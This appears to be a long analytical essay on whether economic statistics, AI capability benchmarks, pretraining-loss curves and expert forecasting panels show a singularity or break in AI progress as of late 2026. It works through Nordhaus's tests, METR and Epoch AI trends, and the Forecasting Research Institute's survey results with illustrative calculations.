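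Nordhaus worked out how American economic statistics should change if a singularity were approaching. In the 2015 version of his paper, five of the seven tests came out negative. For example, growth in real hourly pay should have sped up, but it fell from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent between 2000 and 2013. The other two tests were positive because capital's share of national income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, though slowly. Nordhaus projected that capital's share would not reach 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in his model, until around 2100, give or take twenty years.

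Some people in Silicon Valley reply that the statistics miss much of the benefit of computing because so many of its products are free. Nordhaus answers that businesses buy about three quarters of information technology, and that any benefit to them should appear in their measured output. Consumers' purchases were about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be a quarter of a point, which is worth correcting but too small to hide a singularity. The working paper gives the error as 0.025 points, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake.

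The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise monthly with twelve indicators, three of them based on Nordhaus's. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Expected sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
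|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes | Strong |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Yes | One strong, two mild |
| Capital growing faster than output | No | Left out, because it could go either way |
| Faster fall in the price of capital goods | No | Not tracked |
| Faster wage growth | No | Not tracked |
| Spending moving to fast-improving industries | No | Not tracked |

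The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level, and simulates how far chance alone would move it. A result above the 95th percentile counts as strong, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. An indicator that has kept rising since the 1990s can therefore earn a strong rating, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. Even with no transformation under way, one would expect chance to give two or three of twelve unrelated indicators a mild or strong rating. The lab found six, but some of its indicators are related, since three of them measure computing equipment and software.

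The direct measures of growth were all rated neutral. Real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect to be much richer, were rated mild, up from neutral in an earlier edition. That change is worth watching, though government borrowing and inflation risk can also raise real rates.

### The American economy in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's estimate of 25 November. That is strong growth, but part of it came from building data centres. Like British railway investment in 1847, such spending raises output while it lasts, whether or not what gets built later proves useful.

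Productivity is a better test, since it measures what workers produce with the technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is faster growth than in the early 1990s but slower than the 2.43 percent a year of the computer boom that followed. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which measured productivity first suffers while firms reorganise around a technology, then rises as they benefit from the changes. The theory may be right, but the latest figure is near the bottom of its range for the past two years, so growth has not kept rising.

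Labour's falling share of income is the strongest evidence for a break. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, December 2026), and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. In textbook models, the share stays constant when machines get cheaper, unless machines replace workers unusually easily. But in 2015, before such agents existed, Nordhaus had already found that capital's share was rising, so something else can lower labour's share too.

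Capital's share is now 50.4 percent, even if it includes everything that isn't pay. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate behind Nordhaus's projection, it would reach 80 percent around 2089. The new figures barely change his projected date. They also count against a singularity on his wage test, because when labour's share is falling, hourly pay must grow more slowly than output per hour.

The table compares these rates with the others in the argument. A quantity growing at rate *g* a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10 percent, it doubles in 0.693 / 0.0953 = 7.3 years.

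| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World output under farming (Hanson) | 0.08% | 909 years |
| English productivity, 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 350 years |
| English productivity, 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 140 years |
| US output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| World output, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| US output, third quarter of 2026, if sustained | 4.3% | 16 years |
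| World output in Nadella's test | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Hanson's next phase, slower estimate | about 7 million-fold | 2.3 weeks |

### How many years of data it would take

Growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so a small break is hard to see at first. Suppose that American productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in a given year (its standard deviation), and that each year is independent of the others. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they call it real. For a rise of one percentage point, that requires

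*n* = (2 × 1.5 / 1)² = 9 years

Nine years of data give only an even chance of detecting the rise, because luck will push the measured rise below the threshold about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, the true rise must be 2.8 standard errors instead of 2, which takes about 18 years. That assumes we know the old average exactly. If we estimate it from fifty earlier years, we need 27 years. The 18-year figure also assumes a standard deviation of 1.5. It falls to 8 years if the standard deviation is 1 and rises to 31 if it is 2. Recessions and booms that last several years would lengthen all of these estimates.

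A much larger break, such as a rise of five points to around 7 percent a year, would probably be visible after only one year. The absence of such a rise is therefore already informative, while the absence of a one-point rise is not. If the old trend was 1.5 percent, the 2.1 percent figure for 2026 gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.05 for a new trend of 2.5 percent over the old one, assuming the same standard deviation and a normal distribution. For a trend of 8.9 percent, the rate needed to match the Industrial Revolution in twelve years, the Bayes factor is about 1 in 27,000. That nearly rules out the possibility that growth at that rate has already begun, but it could still begin in 2030.

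The most plausible kind of break is a temporary surge in growth, which is also the hardest kind to confirm in time. Electricity added roughly one percentage point a year to American growth for about ten years. If AI does the same, the surge will probably end before economists have the 18 years of data they need to detect it reliably.

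## Looking for a break in AI progress itself

Growth statistics may take a decade or two to confirm a modest speed-up, so anyone who wants an earlier sign has to measure AI itself. Companies release new models every few weeks, which gives researchers far more data than annual growth figures do. If the models' abilities began to improve faster and kept doing so, that would support the part of the claim about pace that concerns AI development, possibly years before any effect on economic output. But ability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to build their own scales, and the main ones give conflicting results for 2026.

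### Eight curves on four measures

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly all the questions and later models answer nearly all of them correctly. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

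Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to this index and to three other measures: the length of tasks that models can complete, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola.

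A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit its data more closely, so the institute judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored its forecasts for the following six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of choosing which AI models to count, partly because frequent releases can look like fast progress.

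On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. They started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On the main index, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6.

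Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, but they imply different futures. If the two-line model is right, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since, whereas under an exponential or a hyperbola it is still speeding up. The data to April 2026 are strong evidence against a single line, but they aren't enough to tell which of the other models is right.

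The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. This makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. AI companies have also prioritized them. A computer can't score a legal strategy or a choice of research topic in the same way, so progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much.

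WeirdML, the measure with no speed-up, also tests programming, so the subject can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions matter, because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on this setup. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest break. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise finds that one curve fits the results well from June 2023 to February 2026, though it relies on a language model's guesses of how long each task would take people.

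### One line or two

A small example shows why the later data matter so much. Suppose an index has these seven half-yearly scores, which are invented but rise at roughly the rates Epoch AI found:

| Half-year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 120 | 124 | 125 | 129 | 137 | 143 | 151 |

The slope of the best single line is the sum of (*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) divided by the sum of (*x* − mean *x*)², where *x* is the half-year and *y* the score. This gives 143 / 28 = 5.1 points per half-year. The line passes through the mean score, 132.7, at the mean half-year, 3, so its prediction for half-year 7 is 132.7 + 4 × 5.1 = 153.1.

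The two-line fit splits the record after half-year 3. The first line rises 2.8 points per half-year and the second rises 7. The second line passes through its mean of 143.7 at half-year 5, so it predicts 143.7 + 2 × 7 = 157.7 for half-year 7.

On the seven known scores, the single line is off by 2.0 points on average and the two lines by 0.5. That proves little, because two lines have twice as many numbers to adjust, and we chose the split after seeing the data. If the next score is 157, the single line will miss by 3.9 points and the two lines by 0.7. If it is 152, the single line will miss by 1.1 points and the two lines by 5.7, and the apparent break would look like a run of good models.

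Even the score of 157 would be weak evidence of a break. If scores typically scatter by 3 points around the true trend, the Bayes factor in favour of two lines is about 2.2. Epoch AI could be more confident because it repeated the test at many dates and on several measures, although those measures overlap in what they test.

The same test can be applied to real scores. The first four reasoning models in Epoch AI's record series are o1-mini (136.6, September 2024), o1 (142.7, December), Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6, March 2025) and o3 (147.1, April). A line through them predicts 151.4 for 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The older rate of 6 points a year, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicts 136.8. GPT-5 scored 150, so the new line was about 1 point too high and the old one about 13 too low. About 5 of those 13 points came from a jump with o1-mini, and the rest came from the steeper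 slope afterwards.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates each model's 50 percent *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works alone, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

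METR first estimated, in 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and found a doubling about every four months for models released since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year and the second by 8, so over two years the horizon would grow 11-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted capability scores into METR's units and estimated that by 1 September 2026 the leading models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, more than three working days. A model's 80 percent horizon is shorter than its 50 percent horizon because models are expected to succeed more often on shorter tasks.

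The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the doubling time is unchanged. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

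*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistician's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would seem to speed up in the easier range and slow down afterwards. METR put the time horizon of the best models at about five minutes in early 2023 and about an hour in early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in between could be an artefact of this uneven difficulty. The growth since then can't be explained this way, because it came in the harder range.

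METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's warning that the speed-up may be strongest where computers can check the answers.

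### OpenAI's thirteen models

The newest evidence of a break comes from pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score the result. For each token in a text the model has never seen, we record the probability the model assigns to that token given the text before it, such as the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60 percent the loss would be 0.51.

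On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss (prediction error) of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from being trained to predict text, and he wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety rules.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the figures. The best fit had the lines meeting in February 2026. Before then, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing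 power used in training, would have predicted a slowdown.

The sevenfold speed-up depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from four to ten times. The steep part also includes few models and covers only nine months.

The measurements may also have flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for the change. If a passage has a total loss of 60, the loss per token is 0.60 when the passage is cut into 100 tokens and 0.67 when it is cut into 90 larger ones, although the prediction is equally good. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden, but it can't explain why loss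 fell during 2026. Toby Ord, who argued with MacAskill over priors, suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

### Why loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was making up for lost time. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. The largest training runs take about three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for this.

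The record before 2026 supports this view. According to Mowshowitz, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025. It scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so OpenAI had reached that level a year earlier, though with a larger model.

If OpenAI was catching up, the yearly fall in loss should drop back towards roughly 0.047 in 2027, once the company has used up the backlog. That figure is the average over the four years since the release of ChatGPT. METR's two slopes imply that loss fell by about 0.07 from the release to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. If the fall stays near 0.156 a year, that would count strongly against the catch-up explanation.

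The rival explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence comes from Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises a METR investigation that she did not work on. The investigators found that, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. They concluded that AI was by then probably the main reason. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

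Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so if methods alone caused the doubling, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied that labour by 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

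In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and the extra computing power accounts for 45 percent of the rise (measured in logarithms). In his full calculation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80 percent. Anthropic would still be moving faster, but much of the speedup would depend on spending that may not keep growing.

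AI assistance may not have started Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's discussion thread begun in 2024, breaks down Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's leading edge did not speed up twice, because the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore reflect the same change in training, a year later. Hardly anyone credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistants, which were much weaker in 2024.

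Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

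Anthropic's curve makes it more likely that catching up explains most of OpenAI's sevenfold change, because Anthropic did not have two poor years to make up for and its break was milder. Catching up does not explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but AI assistance and extra computing power are both plausible causes. The explanations can also overlap, since AI agents may have helped OpenAI's engineers solve their pretraining problems.

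### Why the capability indices show no break

If pretraining sped up so much in 2026, the models' overall abilities should have started improving faster too. Yet neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break then. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible reason in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which is roughly how much they gain from thinking longer. A model can improve at this while its loss hardly changes, and both indices allow many output tokens.

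As an invented example, suppose a company's models gained 14 index points in 2025, with 2 from better prediction and 12 from better use of long reasoning. In 2026 they gain another 14, with 10 from prediction and 4 from reasoning. The index rises in a straight line, while a chart of loss alone shows a fivefold speed-up. The break is real, but it is a change in the source of progress rather than the amount.

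Models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but left loss almost unchanged. Loss therefore did not show the 2024 break that Epoch AI found, and the indices have not shown the 2026 break, which may not be a break in ability at all.

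### How a scale can create or remove a bend

Some disagreements about acceleration come from the choice of scale on the chart. The table shows an imaginary model family whose ability rises by one unit every year. We assume that its time horizon doubles with each unit and that its chance of answering a typical test question correctly follows the usual S-shaped curve.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Questions answered |
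|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 15 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 30 minutes | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 hours | 73% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 hours | 88% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 hours | 95% |

Progress in the same models can look different depending on what is plotted. Ability follows a straight line. The horizon in hours curves upward, because the first year added fifteen minutes and the last added four hours. Test scores rise fastest around year 3 and more slowly before and after. Taking a logarithm or converting to percentages can bend a line, but changing units from minutes to hours can't, and neither can setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

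This is why Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On that scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and a bend means the doubling time has changed. The choice is reasonable but not neutral, since Fithian's results suggest that equal steps on the logarithmic scale are not equally hard.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of against time. If OpenAI suddenly trained with far more computing power in 2026, the bend might shrink or disappear on that chart. Time is still the right axis for judging the claim about pace, since users get better models sooner whatever the cause. But computing power is more informative for predicting whether the pace will last, because money and electricity limit how fast it can grow.

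An exponential curve has no special moment. If a quantity doubles every four months, then at any date it is eight times what it was a year before and an eighth of what it will be a year later. Charts of the curve ending in 2023, 2026 and 2029 look identical when stretched to the same height. Each is flat at first and rises sharply near the end, so the "knee" always appears shortly before the present. Altman's "one smooth curve" has the same property, so it gives no reason to pick out the 2020s. An argument for a turning point from the curve alone needs a change in the growth rate, or a level at which something new becomes possible.

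### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

Past technologies offer a base rate for very abrupt progress. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (Katja Grace, 2020) summarises a search by the research group AI Impacts for cases in which a technology suddenly advanced far beyond its previous trend. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. Across 37 trends, they found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the atomic bomb, in explosive power for a given weight; the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in the speed of messages between the continents; and a superconductor discovered in 1987, in the temperature at which it works.

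At most 10 of the 37 trends, or 27 percent, therefore had a jump of more than a century. That is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also counts jumps over each trend's whole record, which can be long. If the records averaged one century, which is only an assumption, there would be ten jumps in 3,700 years, or about one chance in 370 per trend per year.

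By this measure, the recent changes in AI are small, since AI Impacts' smallest category began at ten years of progress. When o1-mini appeared, it was about 5 points above the old trend on Epoch AI's index, which is less than a year of progress at 6 points a year. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. But that rate was unusually slow, and the fall was spread over several models.

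Grace's figures measure jumps in level, but a lasting change in the rate of improvement can matter more. After a one-time jump of five years' progress, a trend stays five years ahead of its old path. If its rate doubles instead, it is five years ahead after five years and twenty years ahead after twenty.

### From better prediction to changed work

Even a lasting break in loss would lead to a break in society only if better prediction became better performance on tasks, then reliable work in real organisations, and then widespread use. Reliable work in organisations already looks much harder to achieve than the benchmarks suggest. Naam compared his 26.7-hour estimate with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At the same 80 percent success rate, his estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).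 OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

The gap is probably smaller than those ratios imply. Part of it arises because staff weren't using the models that did best on the benchmark. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Critics also raised the problem of impossible tasks. If no one can do a fifth of the requests at every length, no model can succeed on more than 80 percent of them. But impossible tasks alone would hardly explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which real work often lacks.

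A break in society can also happen without a break in AI progress. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 20 steps to finish a job, one mistake ruins the result, and its error rate halves every year. In the first year, it makes errors on 10 percent of steps and finishes about 12 percent of jobs (0.9^20). In the second year, it makes errors on 5 percent of steps and finishes about 36 percent of jobs, and in the next two years it finishes about 60 and then 78 percent. A firm that needs the agent to succeed more often than it fails would have no use for it in the first two years and might reorganise a department around it in the third. The error rate fell at the same steady pace throughout, so someone watching it for a sudden change would have had no warning.

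## Reading forecasts that rank AI against past technologies

Growth figures and capability scores can't yet show how large AI's total effect will be, so researchers have asked informed people directly where AI will rank among past technologies.

### Silver's scale

The American statistician Nate Silver proposed the *Technological Richter Scale* in his book *On the Edge* (2024). As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and higher levels are rarer. Level 1 is a half-formed idea in the shower, Post-it notes are at 6.0, and the video recorder is just below 7. The table shows Silver's examples for the top four levels beside those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that uses his scale.

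| Level | Silver's examples | The panel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7, technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
| 8, technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
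| 10, start of a new epoch | AI taking humanity's dominant position | The rise of humans |

An earthquake releases a measurable amount of energy, but a technology's effect on society has no unit, so people disagree about where each technology belongs on the scale. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, objects that Silver ranks blockchain, the record-keeping method behind Bitcoin, above the microwave oven. When he polled his readers, they put blockchain far below several level-6 inventions. They also put electricity well ahead of the internet and the car, although all three are at level 8. Each level spans a tenfold range, so people with quite different opinions can choose the same one. Evans, who compares AI with the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare it with electricity, would all answer "8".

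The panel asks about AI's "net impact" at the end of 2040, but both "net" and the date are unclear. Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they could destroy humanity, but a technology whose great benefits and harms cancel out might have little net impact. The date is a bigger problem. The end of 2040 is 18 years after the release of ChatGPT, and about 18 years after Edison opened his first central stations, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories. Someone who expects AI to follow electricity's path exactly could answer 8, for the eventual effect, or something much lower, for the effect by 2040.

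### Who answers, and for what reward

The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three rounds drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom placed in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year and typically spend 44 minutes on a survey. They give probabilities and write out their reasons.

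Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, only 280 had answered at least one survey. Compared with the experts the institute first set out to recruit, those who answered were twice as likely to have ties to effective altruism (28 percent against 14), a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, and less than half as likely to work at a leading AI laboratory (8 percent against 18). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, an economist who thinks AI is a passing fashion may be less willing to answer questions about it every month than a colleague of the same age at the same university who takes AI more seriously.

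The institute pays prizes for accuracy on questions that events will settle, but it will never score the question about Silver's scale, which it calls "inherently subjective". Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. The panel's best-known answers are therefore among those that earn no reward for accuracy.

Readers can easily misinterpret such results, as a different question from the first round shows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.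 The question about Silver's scale asks for probabilities directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

### The answers in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked about the scale in the summer of 2025 and asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the new results.

| Average probability for 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
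|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
| Level 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| Level 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |

Experts assigned 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, for a total of 35 percent for the top two levels. The two expert columns are not fully comparable, because some people answered only once. Among those who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. If each level is ten times the last, the experts' rise of 0.20 means they expect an effect about 1.6 times as large as before, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 means they expect one about 2.5 times as large.

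The experts also agreed more with each other, as the share who thought level 8 the most probable grew from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

Later rounds have covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. So the latest published answers on Silver's scale are from May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

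### From the distribution to a single number

The chance of level 9 or above is a simple sum, 24 + 11 = 35 percent. The expected level takes one assumption, because the institute's summary doesn't say how experts divided the remaining 30 percent. If they divided it as in 2025, about 17 points go to level 7 and 13 to level 6 or below, which we can count as 6:

(10 × 0.11) + (9 × 0.24) + (8 × 0.35) + (7 × 0.17) + (6 × 0.13) = 8.03

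That is close to the published mean of 8.06. Experts give level 8 itself only about one chance in three, so the mean does not show a consensus that AI will be another electricity. The mean would be almost the same if half the panel were sure of level 7 and half were sure of level 9, or if every member were torn between those levels. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the spread, on the questions where they could separate the two. The mean changed little between the two rounds, but 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by as much.

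Averaging levels also plays down the extremes, because the scale is logarithmic. Take the tenfold steps literally and call the effect of a level-8 technology 1. The expected effect is then

(100 × 0.11) + (10 × 0.24) + (1 × 0.35) + (0.1 × 0.17) + (0.01 × 0.13) ≈ 13.8

which corresponds to level 9.1 instead of 8.0. Four-fifths of it comes from the 11 percent on level 10. If experts moved ten of those eleven points down to level 8, the mean level would fall by only 0.2, but the expected effect would fall from 13.8 to 3.9. Nobody should take these figures as measurements, since the effects have no unit. They do show that the most important disagreement is about how likely level 10 is, and the mean barely registers it.

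Mowshowitz disagrees with the panel, which thinks level 9 is more than twice as likely as level 10. He finds it hard to imagine progress stopping at level 9, because he thinks an AI that powerful would soon lead to level 10. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it will happen by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35 percent for level 9 or above. Some panelists apparently believe that AI could match the Industrial Revolution without being AGI. Part of the gap may also arise because the 35 percent is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other figures are medians.

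### The panel's record so far

Some of the panel's other forecasts can already be checked. In August and September 2025, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30 percent or less, and another quarter at 81 percent or more.

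On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even people who followed the subject closely had little warning. That August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis.

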